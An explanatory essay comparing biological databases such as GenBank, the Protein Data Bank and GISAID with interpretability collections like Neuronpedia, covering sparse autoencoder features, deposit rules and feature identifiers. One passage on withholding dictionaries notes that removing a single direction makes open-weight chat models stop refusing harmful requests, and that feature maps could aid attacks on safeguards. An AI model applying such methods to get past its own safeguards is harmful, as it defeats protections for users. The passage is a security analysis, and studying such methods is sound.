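# What community biological databases teach about building shared interpretability infrastructure

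## What are community biological databases, and what is their counterpart in interpretability?

Community biological databases are collections of data about genes, proteins and organisms that many laboratories contribute to and anyone can search. *Gene Ontology* (Lewis, 2004) traces them back to the 1960s, when Margaret Dayhoff published the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*. Later databases include the Protein Data Bank (three-dimensional protein shapes, 1970s), GenBank (DNA and RNA sequences, 1982), Swiss-Prot (protein functions, 1986) and FlyBase (fruit fly genetics, 1993). Biologists today normally start studying an unfamiliar gene by comparing it with the entries in these databases.

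Researchers in interpretability, a much younger field, study the numbers inside an AI model to explain how it arrives at its outputs. In the last few years they have begun to build public collections of their own. The best known is Neuronpedia, a website and database whose entries describe parts of language models. In an August 2025 joint post by five organisations, the interpretability researchers Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argued that AI models resemble living organisms in that nobody deliberately programmed their mechanisms, so understanding them is closer to natural science than to engineering.

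### Archives and knowledgebases

An archive, such as GenBank or the Protein Data Bank, keeps primary data deposited by the researchers who produced them. A knowledgebase holds statements about biological objects, compiled by its staff from papers and predictions. Swiss-Prot, now the expert-reviewed part of the larger protein database UniProt, is a knowledgebase. So is FlyBase, one of the model organism databases, so called because each covers one heavily studied species. Lewis makes much the same distinction, between broad archival repositories and databases annotated by specialists who know the peculiarities of their organism.

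Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has entries of both kinds. One of its entries in the Protein Data Bank has the accession number 4HHB, a permanent identifier that papers can cite. This entry describes haemoglobin's structure and contains almost nothing about what the protein does. It opens with a title (the structure of human haemoglobin without oxygen, at a resolution of 1.74 ångströms), the names of the depositors, Giulio Fermi and Max Perutz, and a deposit date in March 1984. Next come the experimental method, X-ray crystallography, and figures for how well the proposed structure fits the X-ray data. The entry then lists the amino-acid sequences of the protein's four chains and the other molecules present, chiefly the four haem groups that hold the iron. The rest, by far the longest part, is a table with one line per atom, giving its element, the amino acid and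 chain it belongs to, its three coordinates, and a number for how blurred its position is.

That information is in Swiss-Prot, where entry P68871 covers one of the two types of chain in the same protein. The entry gives the protein's name, gene (HBB), species and sequence of 147 amino acids, and records that the protein helps carry oxygen from the lungs to the tissues. Other fields describe how the chain joins three others and list diseases and known variants, including the single amino acid change that causes sickle-cell disease. Biologists call the statements attached to an entry annotations, and many of these have an evidence code, a tag for the kind of evidence behind them. The entry also cites papers and links to entries in other databases, including 4HHB.

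Curators compiled P68871 from multiple experiments. Curation is the work of selecting, checking, describing and correcting entries. A depositor can introduce a mistake by misreporting an experiment, while a curator can do so by misreading a paper or leaving in a claim that later work has overturned. The two roles overlap somewhat, because people who submit a sequence to GenBank usually also mark its genes and name their likely products. An archive can therefore contain a good deal of annotation that no curator wrote.

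### One feature, from neuron to circuit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google DeepMind, the list has 2,304 numbers. Gemma is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and recompute everything that follows. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron produces one number for each token, called its activation.

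Early work catalogued neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the hypothesis that models encode many more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore look for features instead. The survey defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, in practice usually a direction, whose activation both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. The causal requirement is hard to meet, and most of what a database displays about a feature bears on the predictive one.

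The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large learned set. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form, which with simpler letters is:

z = f(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the list of activations for one token, E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. E maps h to a much longer list, and f sets negative values to zero, along with small positive ones in some versions, so that most of z is zero. D maps z back to ĥ, an estimate of h. Training makes ĥ closer to h while limiting the number of non-zero entries in z. Each position in z is one feature, and the matching column of D is its direction in the model. The features of one trained SAE form its dictionary.

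One such dictionary, for layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, has 16,384 features, of which about 77 are active on an average token. Number 8460 is a Texas feature. Its page on Neuronpedia has these fields:

- A label, meaning a short description in words of what the feature responds to or does: "references to the state of Texas and its related institutions". Beside it stand the labelling method and the language model that wrote the label, GPT-4o mini.
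- The output tokens that the feature makes more likely, headed by "Texas", with "Dallas" and "Austin" further down, and the tokens that it makes less likely, which are an odd assortment of programming terms and foreign words.
- The activation density, 0.487%, which is the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all.
- The configuration: which SAE, which layer, and which text Neuronpedia ran through the model to build the page (36,864 passages of 128 tokens each).

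A density of 0.487% means the feature is active on about one token in 205, which is high for a feature about Texas in a general collection of text. The feature is probably also active, perhaps weakly, on things the label does not cover.

Neuronpedia's guide to such pages, *SAE Features*, describes further fields: the passages that activate the feature most, a box for testing it on new text, votes and scores for labels, and comments. It also gives the format of a feature's identifier, which is the model, the SAE and the feature's number.

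So a feature page is both an archive entry and a knowledgebase entry. The density and token lists are computed outputs, comparable to the coordinates in 4HHB. The label, which people read first, is an annotation, comparable to the line on function in P68871.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together produce a behaviour. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the phrase "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completes with "Austin". Lin hypothesised that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, combines that with the idea of a capital, and arrives at Austin. Lin tested this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening chosen features while the model runs. When Lin suppressed the "capital" features, the model answered "Texas". When Lin suppressed the "Texas" features,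 it answered "Albany", the capital of New York, and when Lin added a California feature, it answered "Sacramento". Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" rather than proof, which seems right for three interventions on one sentence.

The record behind this experiment is an attribution graph. Its nodes represent input tokens, active features, candidate outputs and error, which is the part of the computation that the features fail to reproduce. Each connection has a weight for the direct effect of one node on another. Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen, in their part of the joint post of August 2025, report that in many cases there is too much error to trace the important circuits. They add that a graph traces one run on one prompt, so it can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how the model stores facts about capitals in general.

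The Texas nodes in that graph are separate entries from feature 8460. According to the Dallas graph's page in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, the graph uses transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of one block of the model from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. Transcoders have their own dictionaries, so one model has at least two sets of entries for Texas.

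### Neuronpedia in late 2026

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. For a while he ran it as a game in which players wrote the labels. In early 2024 it turned to serving researchers. On 31 March 2025, the project published its code and all its public data, as Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. The data came to more than 4 terabytes and covered 11 models, with over 60 million features and similar units, over 50 million labels and over 3 billion activations. Anyone can now run a private copy or fork the project.

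By late 2026 the collection was broader. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* counts 8.6 million neurons in 10 models, and more than 36,000 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in 37 models. Neuronpedia's home page lists over five terabytes of data and about forty models, all open-weight. The total number of features is less clear. The home page offers a search over more than 50 million, but *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) counts over 64 million for a single release, so 50 million cannot be the current total.

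The kinds of object have changed faster than the counts. At the open-sourcing most of the collection consisted of neurons, SAE features and their relatives. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the project's blog, dates what came next:

| Date | New kind of object | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Attribution graphs | Anthropic and its research fellows |
| November 2025 | Temporal feature analysis, which separates what the context predicts from what is new | Academic researchers |
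| January 2026 | Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how far a model has drifted from its assistant persona | Anthropic's research fellows |
| April 2026 | Attention nodes in attribution graphs | OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University |
| April 2026 | Pages for a model in which most weights are zero | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English | Anthropic |
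| June 2026 | Attention heads | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens, which shows concepts that a model "holds in mind" at each token | Anthropic |

Anthropic released the method for generating attribution graphs on 29 May 2025, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Two weeks later, Lin (2025) reported in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs, and the total passed 7,000 by August. Researchers can also upload graphs they made elsewhere if the file fits a published format, which is the nearest thing on the site to depositing a structure. A few of the hosted graphs describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model whose weights are not public, so outsiders can read those graphs but cannot recompute them.

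Some later additions were released unfinished. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, urge caution in using the OpenAI pages for research because nobody had yet fully validated the work. The attention heads look more like a conventional collection, with a direct link for each head and bulk downloads of the data, as Lin and Chanin (2026) describe in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

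Five of the eight additions in the table came from Anthropic or its fellows, so Neuronpedia's contents depend heavily on what a few companies choose to release. The additions are also becoming less like entries in a biological database. The Protein Data Bank stores crystallographers' findings, whereas a Jacobian lens is an instrument that researchers fit once to each model and can then apply to any text. Neuronpedia offered fitted lenses for 36 models within days of the launch.

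### Other repositories and tools

Neuronpedia did not train most of the dictionaries it displays. Many, including the one with the Texas feature, come from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's series of releases for its open Gemma models. For the second release, in December 2025, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. The release covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, and the trained weights are on Hugging Face, a public hosting site for models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority, so a third release on that scale may not follow. Alibaba and OpenMOSS have published smaller suites for the Qwen and Llama models.

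Most of the other shared infrastructure is software. SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs, comes from Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. NNsight, a library for reading and changing a model's activations, comes from NDIF, a project that gives researchers remote access to large models. Neuronpedia runs several of its models on NNsight. The circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues generates the attribution graphs.

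Companies have also run atlases. The interpretability company Goodfire built a desktop interface for exploring and steering the features of Meta's Llama 3 8B. According to a note added to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company had deprecated both the interface and its API by February 2026. The SAEs that Goodfire gave away have fared better. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for two other Llama models, and Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced in November 2025 that the SAE for the 70B model was available on the site.

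### Four jobs

Whoever runs such a collection, whether of proteins or of features, has four jobs. The first is to obtain data. For the Texas feature, this took one decision by Google DeepMind to train dictionaries and publish them, whereas GenBank needs thousands of laboratories to keep submitting their data. The second is to describe the data so that strangers can find and compare them, which is hard when two dictionaries for the same model each have their own Texas feature. The third is to judge the data. A language model wrote the label of feature 8460, for example, and the feature's page shows no comments. The fourth is to keep the collection going after the initial enthusiasm or the first grant has run out.

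## How did databases get scientists to deposit their data?

Scientists deposited their data mainly because journals required it. For about twenty years before that, the people who ran sequence databases relied on asking biologists for data, and found that they were glad to use a shared collection but slow to contribute to it.

### The Atlas and GenBank

Margaret Dayhoff, a chemist at a private non-profit institute near Washington, collected the 70 sequences in the first edition of the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure* (1965) by searching journals. According to *Collectionner ou expérimenter ?* (Strasser, 2007), a history of the early sequence collections, this method soon became difficult as the literature grew. The first edition cited fewer than a hundred papers containing sequences, and the count passed a thousand within seven years. Dayhoff therefore asked biochemists to send her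 new sequences before publication, even incomplete ones. She mailed the first volume free to every author whose sequence it contained, hoping for data in return.

Some scientists complied, but others hesitated, probably because working out a protein's sequence could take years and the reward was a journal paper. Dayhoff and her co-editors had announced that they did not want to get involved in questions of priority, so an early deposit earned no credit and could help a rival working on the same protein. According to Strasser, biologists of the period assumed that unpublished data belonged to whoever had produced them and published data belonged to everyone.

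Dayhoff went against both parts of this understanding in running the Atlas, by asking for unpublished data and by copyrighting and selling a compilation of published data. The price was low ($3.50 for the 1966 edition), and she needed the money for printing because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was increasingly reluctant to support the Atlas. One researcher still compared her to a collector of folk songs who copyrights the songbook, and asked whether he would have to pay her for singing "John Henry". She was also in no hurry to distribute the collection on magnetic tape. The fifth volume sold 1,765 printed copies, while only seven copies of the tapes went out, though few biologists then had a computer to read them.

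Strasser explains this sympathetically. Colleagues gave Dayhoff little credit for collecting, so her main chance of scientific recognition was the evolutionary trees she could compute from the collection. In 1969 the biochemist John Edsall warned her that she might not get into the American Society of Biological Chemists. The society wanted research that was clearly the candidate's own, and Edsall thought compiling the Atlas hardly qualified.

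By the late 1970s laboratories could sequence DNA quickly, and the NIH invited bids to run a national database of DNA sequences. The physicist Walter Goad, who had been collecting sequences at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes the contest in Goad (1983), *GenBank*. There were three main bids, one from Dayhoff's group and two from Los Alamos. The laboratory had to bid jointly with outside firms and could not favour one over another, so Goad's group wrote one proposal with each of two companies. In September 1982 the group learned that the NIH had chosen its bid with Bolt Beranek and Newman, a computing firm that had helped build the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet.

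Christian Burks, a biologist who joined Goad's group before the first bid, told Heller (2012) in an interview that openness was "maybe the prevailing factor" in the group's success. Los Alamos gave its data to anyone who asked, which was unusual for a nuclear weapons laboratory. Goad saw the advantage and argued in a 1981 letter, quoted by Strasser, that molecular biologists needed to be sure of free access, since the main competitor was increasingly entangled in proprietary arrangements. Burks was on the winning side, however, and did not sit on the review panel. He also mentions other reasons, such as a collection that already worked and colleagues who were used to large computers.

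Strasser cites another advantage, Goad's negotiations with the editors of twenty leading journals to make authors deposit their sequences. That arrangement can't have been in place when the NIH decided, though a plan for it may have helped. Strasser's source is a letter of March 1983, and that fall Goad wrote that the group was still "trying to get support from the journals".

GenBank was also not quite free of charge at first. Goad liked having a commercial partner partly because a firm could collect user fees, which he thought necessary if only to discourage abuse. Users' freedom to pass the data on mattered more than the fees, and by 1983 Dayhoff's own institute was distributing GenBank to its customers.

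Strasser's *The Experimenter's Museum* (2011) describes the founding of GenBank as a meeting of two traditions: natural history, which depends on collecting and comparing, and experimental biology, which has its own ideas of credit and ownership. What happened next supports this account. The Los Alamos group won the GenBank contract with a more open policy than Dayhoff's, but then had the same trouble she'd had getting scientists to deposit their data.

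### Accession numbers before publication

Goad's staff still had to find sequences in journals and type them in. They underestimated the job, because many papers that contained sequences couldn't be identified by their titles. In late 1983 GenBank held about two million bases (the letters of DNA) and was growing by about a million a year, but the staff couldn't type in sequences as fast as journals published them. Burks recalled that by the end of the first five-year contract, sequences reached the database an average of one and a half to two years after publication. Even with free access, a database that far out of date was of little use to someone who had just sequenced a gene and wanted to know whether anyone had seen it before.

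Long sequences were also a problem for the journals, filling pages that nobody could use. Greg Hamm, who started a similar library at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in Heidelberg in 1981, remembered journals printing sequences in ever smaller type (Perkel, *The First DNA Sequence Database*).

The solution suited both sides. An author sent the sequence to a database before publication and received an accession number, which the journal asked for as proof. *Nucleic Acids Research* began requiring the number on 1 January 1988. "Most people won't do it unless they are forced to," the journal's European editor, Richard Walker, told Weisberg in *Journal to Ask For Prior Filing Of Gene Data*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* announced a similar rule in 1989. In *Genome Database Booms As Journals Take The Hard Line*, Anderson counted nearly a dozen journals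 that refused sequence papers without a GenBank number, and others that strongly encouraged authors to get one.

The rule worked because depositing data was a small chore and scientists badly wanted to publish. Burks said that few of the journals wanted to police the policy, but that stating it was enough, since authors who are about to get a paper accepted will do almost anything an editor asks. For scientists who feared being scooped, the databases offered to keep a sequence confidential until the paper came out. Because authors now entered the data themselves, it no longer mattered that the staff couldn't grow exponentially along with the data.

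The journals were not the only cause of what followed, because GenBank's second contract also brought roughly ten times the resources of the first. By the end of that contract, according to Burks, most sequences became public almost as soon as the paper appeared. This drop in the delay, from nearly two years to almost nothing, is better evidence of the combined effect of the journals and the money than GenBank's growth is. GenBank went from about 10 million bases in late 1986 to about 100 million in late 1992, but sequencing machines were spreading in the same years and the database would have grown anyway. More than 20,000 scientists submitted sequences in 2011, while the first Atlas had drawn on the work of about 160.

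At first, the American and European databases duplicated each other's work more or less at random. They then divided up the data entry and exchanged the results, and Japan's database joined a few years later. Authors therefore only had to deposit their data once.

Crystallographers held out longer. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, and its managers spent much of the next two decades pleading with them to deposit coordinates. Most crystallographers agreed in principle that the data behind a published claim should be public, but they disagreed about what counted as data, and many considered raw measurements internal to the laboratory. In 1987 the crystallographer Richard Dickerson complained to the president of the American Crystallographic Association that raw data were unavailable for three-quarters of the published structures of certain molecules, and called the custom "an outright scandal".

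The International Union of Crystallography adopted a deposit policy in 1989, and journals began to require deposit around the same time. Depositors could still keep their coordinates private for up to a year after publication, and leading journals did not insist on release on the day of publication until the late 1990s. The archive held about 500 structures at the end of 1990 and more than 13,000 ten years later. Better X-ray sources and easier ways of producing proteins account for some of that growth, but the archive could grow only if scientists deposited the structures they solved.

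### Release before publication

Journals cannot make scientists deposit data before they are ready to publish. This became a serious problem in the 1990s, because the Human Genome Project's centres were going to produce sequence for years before anyone wrote the main paper. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that centres should release assembled stretches of more than 1,000 bases, preferably within 24 hours.

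The idea came from biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans*. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had mapped the worm's genome with colleagues and shared the map with other worm researchers as they built it, on magnetic tape and over slow early networks. That community had about 100 laboratories by the late 1980s. Sulston and Waterston later ran two of the largest human sequencing centres.

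Compliance with the Bermuda rule was patchy. Even Sulston's and Waterston's centres sometimes missed the daily target, and the heads of some other centres never tried to meet it. Funders in Germany, Japan and France had to work around national policies that favoured patents, and in some cases gave companies in their own countries early access to the data. The rule still had force where it mattered most, because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, wrote it into their policies for the project. By 1999 five large centres dominated the work. A few funders can enforce a rule much more easily on a handful of centres that depend on them than on thousands of laboratories.

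Daily release revived producers' fear that others would publish on their data first. In 2002 a genome researcher at Woods Hole, whose group had put a microbe's sequence online, protested when another group published an evolutionary analysis of it first. At Fort Lauderdale in January 2003, scientists and funders agreed on a division of duties for large projects meant to serve a whole field. Producers would release data early and describe in advance what they planned to analyse. Users would cite the producers and leave them a fair chance to publish the first overall analysis, and funders would support the arrangement. Participants at a 2009 meeting in Toronto extended the agreement to other kinds of large biological datasets and asked producers to give timelines, ideally in a short paper that others could cite. Neither agreement set up a body to enforce it, and both depended on editors, referees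 and reputation.

Journals could also make exceptions to their mandates. Celera Genomics, founded in 1998 to sequence the human genome faster than the public project, planned to sell access to its database. *Science* normally required the data behind such papers to be in a public database, but it agreed to consider Celera's paper without this, as Moore reported in *or is it the other way around?*. Celera said that it had offered to put the data in GenBank on condition that nobody used them to compete with it, and that the public project refused because its international agreements allowed no such limit. The company made hundreds of millions of dollars from subscriptions. In 2005 it closed the service and released 30 billion bases of human, rat and mouse data through GenBank, according to Agres in *Dueling Databases*. The data became public because Celera had stopped selling them, not because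 of the journal's rule.

### GISAID's user agreement

GISAID, a database of virus sequences, instead set conditions on the use of its data. During the bird flu outbreaks of the mid-2000s, some countries, especially Indonesia, resented handing over virus samples and data that foreign laboratories would use to write papers and foreign companies would use to make vaccines. GISAID offered a compromise. Scientists proposed it in 2006, and its database opened in 2008. Anyone who registers under their real name can use the data for free, but they must agree to acknowledge the laboratories that supplied the sequences, try to collaborate with them, and not share the data with anyone who hasn't agreed to the same terms.

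The agreement addressed the worry that had held back Dayhoff's contributors, and laboratories responded by depositing data. Chinese scientists deposited some of the first genomes of the new coronavirus in GISAID in January 2020, and the collection later passed 15 million sequences of the virus, well ahead of GenBank. Some of those laboratories would surely have deposited their data somewhere anyway, but scientists in poorer countries have often said that they trust GISAID more than an archive with no conditions.

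The drawback is that nobody can build freely on the collection. Researchers cannot publish the sequences behind their analyses, and websites need GISAID's permission to display them. In early 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking colleagues to deposit coronavirus sequences in the fully open archives as well.

GISAID's governance has caused more bitterness. Access depends on an agreement, so somebody has to decide who has broken it. In March 2023 an international group analysed sequences that Chinese scientists had uploaded from the Wuhan market where many of the first known Covid patients had worked or shopped. GISAID accused the group of breaking the terms and temporarily suspended its members' access. Other scientists complained of losing access without a clear explanation, and found it hard to learn who was in charge.

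GISAID was still the largest collection of coronavirus genomes in 2025, but it now has a competitor that also lets depositors share data conditionally, with milder restrictions. Pathoplexus, which opened in 2024 for several other viruses, lets depositors restrict the use of their sequences for up to a year, after which the data become fully open. This gives data producers most of what they want from conditional access and leaves the database's managers less room to make arbitrary decisions.

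### Who could demand deposit in interpretability?

The accession-number rule depended on biologists needing to publish in journals. Interpretability researchers can manage fairly easily without them. Much of the field's best-known work appears as preprints, blog posts or pages on a company's own site, where no editor can require researchers to deposit their data.

Conferences are the nearest equivalent, and their rules are milder. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to state on a checklist whether they provide code and data, but they can answer no if they give a reason. Since 2025, its datasets and benchmarks track has required authors to make their data available when they submit, with a machine-readable description, or risk rejection without review. That requirement does not normally apply to a paper reporting a few striking features from a newly trained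 sparse autoencoder.

A conference could extend the requirement. Students and academics would comply because they need conference papers, but a company that is content to publish on its own site would be unaffected. The Bermuda Principles look like a more promising model, because a few organisations produce most of the very large dictionaries, as a few centres once produced most of the human genome sequence. But public and charitable money funded those centres, whereas Google DeepMind and Anthropic pay for their own interpretability work. Philanthropic funders could make deposit a condition of grants, which would be cheap and sensible but would reach only the smaller producers.

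Yet companies and researchers contribute a good deal without any mandate. Neuronpedia lists about 35 releases, and roughly a third come from companies or their research fellows. Google DeepMind contributed both generations of Gemma Scope, and Alibaba contributed Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for its Qwen models. The list also includes OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and its weight-sparse models, whose circuits are meant to be easier to read. Many of the other releases come from academics and individuals, including five from the researcher David Chanin.

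Interpretability researchers have different motives for sharing than biologists had in the 1980s. Training a dictionary for an open model costs money, but releasing it rarely lets a rival publish its maker's next discovery first, and the maker becomes better known as other people use it. Besides sharing its circuit-tracing tools, Anthropic spent considerable time helping other organisations implement the method properly, as Lin recounts. Four teams then divided the work of building and comparing eleven kinds of transcoder, which would have been burdensome for one team. Goodfire's release was closer to marketing. The Llama dictionaries that Balsam and colleagues released in January 2025 were the ones used in Ember, the company's programming interface for steering models, and the announcement ended by inviting readers with their own models to get in touch.

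Voluntary deposit leaves an incomplete collection. Goodfire's release covered only layer 19 of the smaller model and layer 50 of the larger. Neuronpedia still lists "Under Peer Review" in place of the makers' names for two of the older releases. Nobody knows how many dictionaries researchers have trained for a paper and then left on a university server. GenBank's staff could estimate their backlog by scanning journals. Someone could do the same for interpretability by checking which of a year's preprints link to weights that still download.

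Such gaps would probably matter less in interpretability than in biology, at least for open-weight models. When a crystallographer doesn't deposit a structure, the next laboratory has to grow the crystals again, whereas if a student doesn't deposit a dictionary, others can pay for the computing to train a similar one from the same public model. The new dictionary won't be identical, though, which makes the student's particular claims harder to check. A modest rule would help a lot with this: a paper that makes claims about numbered features should link to the dictionary that contains them.

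### What laboratories keep back

Recomputing doesn't help with closed models. Neuronpedia's list of models includes recent open ones such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, but none from the Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 families. In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one of 16 million on GPT-4. Both published papers and let readers browse a selection of features, but neither released the dictionary for its commercial model. OpenAI did release its code and a set of dictionaries for GPT-2. Since then, companies have continued to publish their methods, with worked examples on open models, while keeping the dictionaries for their best models private.

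There are commercial reasons for this, since a dictionary can reveal things competitors would like to know. Each feature's direction has as many numbers as the model uses internally to represent a token, so anyone who downloads a dictionary can work out the model's width. Labels and activating passages might also reveal something about the training data.

Security is the more respectable reason, but it is weaker than it sounds for dictionaries alone. Researchers have made open-weight chat models stop refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction from their activations, so a map of such directions would be useful to an attacker. But the attacker would also need to change activations inside the model, which customers of a closed model cannot do. The danger becomes serious if someone steals the weights or if the company lets outsiders steer the model. Detailed knowledge of a model's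 features could also make it easier to write prompts that get past its safeguards, though how much easier is an open question.

An agreement like GISAID's would do little to persuade companies to share more, because it helps with credit, which is not what holds them back. A promise not to pass data on also protects secrets poorly, because GISAID's penalty for a breach, loss of access, comes after the damage and cannot undo it. Archives for human genetic data are a closer precedent for closed models. Human geneticists faced a similar problem with data that could identify patients, so between 2007 and 2013 the American, European and Japanese sequence databases set up separate archives where researchers must apply for access and say what they want to do with the data.

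Even those archives provide data that a researcher can analyse alone. A list of features from a closed model is much less useful. To test a label, someone has to steer the feature while the model runs, as Lin did with the Texas features, and only the company can do that with a closed model. An outsider could study a file of labels and activating passages from Claude but couldn't test whether the labels were right. The hosted Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs have the same limitation.

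So conditional access would have to be limited to running experiments. Approved researchers would submit prompts and interventions, the company or a trusted host would run them, and the researchers would see the results but never the weights. The disputes at GISAID suggest that the company should not also decide who has broken the rules, because researchers with awkward findings would be the most likely to lose access. An outside body could handle admissions and complaints. It could also set an expiry date, as Pathoplexus does, after which a retired model's dictionary would become public unless the company could show a specific danger. A company might well refuse even that, and no editor or funder can currently require it.

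## Can a model feature be a stable entry, as a gene or a protein is?

When a paper cites a numbered feature, the number is useful only if readers can use it to find the same feature years later. Biological databases have made this possible for decades, even as biologists corrected sequences, renamed genes and changed their minds about which proteins were distinct. A feature's number can last just as long, because it is a position in a file. But if someone trains a second dictionary on the same model and text, many of the features in the first one don't appear in it.

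### How biological identifiers survive change

GenBank adds a version number to each accession number, so the full number always identifies one exact sequence. If a depositor corrected one base in the record U49845.1, it would become U49845.2, and the old version would stay available. Changes to the annotation don't change the version number. The Protein Data Bank sometimes replaces whole entries. In 1984, the haemoglobin structure 4HHB replaced an earlier one, 1HHB, and the archive still redirects searches for the old code to the new one.

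UniProt's curators also merge and split entries. When two entries turn out to describe the same protein, curators combine them under one accession number and keep the other as a secondary number. Splitting is messier. The haemoglobin chain in entry P68871 has the same sequence in humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, and Swiss-Prot once covered all three species in one entry, P02023. Curators later gave each species its own entry and listed P02023 as a secondary number in all three. A reader who follows that number from an old paper still reaches the right protein, but has to work out which species the paper was about.

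Names change too, so databases keep them separate from identifiers. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) approves one name and one short symbol for each human gene, and gives the gene a number that has no meaning of its own. The blog post *Databases as Ontologies Part 2* (2025) reproduces the record for HGNC:100, a gene for a channel that senses acid. The gene's symbol is now ASIC1, but it used to be ACCN2, and some papers call the gene BNaC2. All three lead to the same record. In 2020 the committee renamed 27 genes, including SEPT1 and MARCH1, because Microsoft Excel kept turning their symbols into dates, but it left their numbers unchanged.

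Many protein entries are near-duplicates, and UniProt groups these in a collection called UniRef. UniRef100 combines identical sequences, while UniRef90 and UniRef50 group sequences that are at least 90% or 50% identical to a chosen member of the cluster. UniProt recomputes the clusters for each release, so a cluster's members and name can change. Biologists use the clusters to speed up searches and reduce duplication, but they normally cite the individual protein entries.

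All of this works because the object exists independently of its record. If every copy of the record P68871 vanished, any laboratory could sequence the gene from a blood sample and get the same 147 amino acids, apart from the occasional variant. Curators withdraw some entries, often for genes that software predicted but nobody could confirm. They can do this because other people can check whether a gene exists.

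### Training the same dictionary twice

On Neuronpedia, the address of a feature in one of Alibaba's recent dictionaries is "qwen3.5-9b", then "15-qwenscope-res-64k", then the feature's number. That address will work as long as someone keeps the file, but that doesn't mean another laboratory could find the same feature independently.

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed, which is unrelated to the language model. If a dictionary were a list of features the model really has, training with a new seed should produce the same features in a different order.

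Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this. They trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, and changed only the seed. To compare two features they used cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The standard Hungarian algorithm then pairs every feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize the total similarity.

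Paulo and Belrose ran the matching twice, once for each of a feature's two directions. The encoder direction (a row of E in the formula given earlier) determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction (a column of D) is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

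In this small example with invented numbers, dictionaries A and B have three features each. In each cell, the first number compares decoder directions and the second compares encoder directions.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.40 |
| A3 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.20 |

There are six ways to pair off the features, and four of them total less than 1 on either set of numbers. That leaves two:

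- A1 with B2, A2 with B1, A3 with B3. The decoder total is 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.35 = 2.10, and the encoder total is 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 1.70.
- A1 with B2, A2 with B3, A3 with B1. The decoder total is 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.75 = 2.00, and the encoder total is 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.72 = 2.02.

The decoder matching pairs A2 with B1, but the encoder matching pairs it with B3, so A2 fails the test. A3 fails too, because its match also differs between the two matchings. A1 passes because both matchings pair it with B2 and both similarities are above 0.7, so one of the three features is shared.

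A2 and A3 both resemble B1. This could happen if dictionary A had one feature for Texan cities and another for Texan politics, while B had a single Texas feature. A looser rule that lets several features match the same one would count both A2 and A3 as matched, based on their decoder directions. The choice of rule matters less in real dictionaries than this example suggests. The shared fraction hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose used the looser rule, matching each feature to its nearest neighbour.

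The threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. This is much closer than chance would produce, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In an earlier blog version of the work, EleutherAI, the research group both belong to, explained that 0.7 excluded over 99% of the features whose two matchings disagreed.

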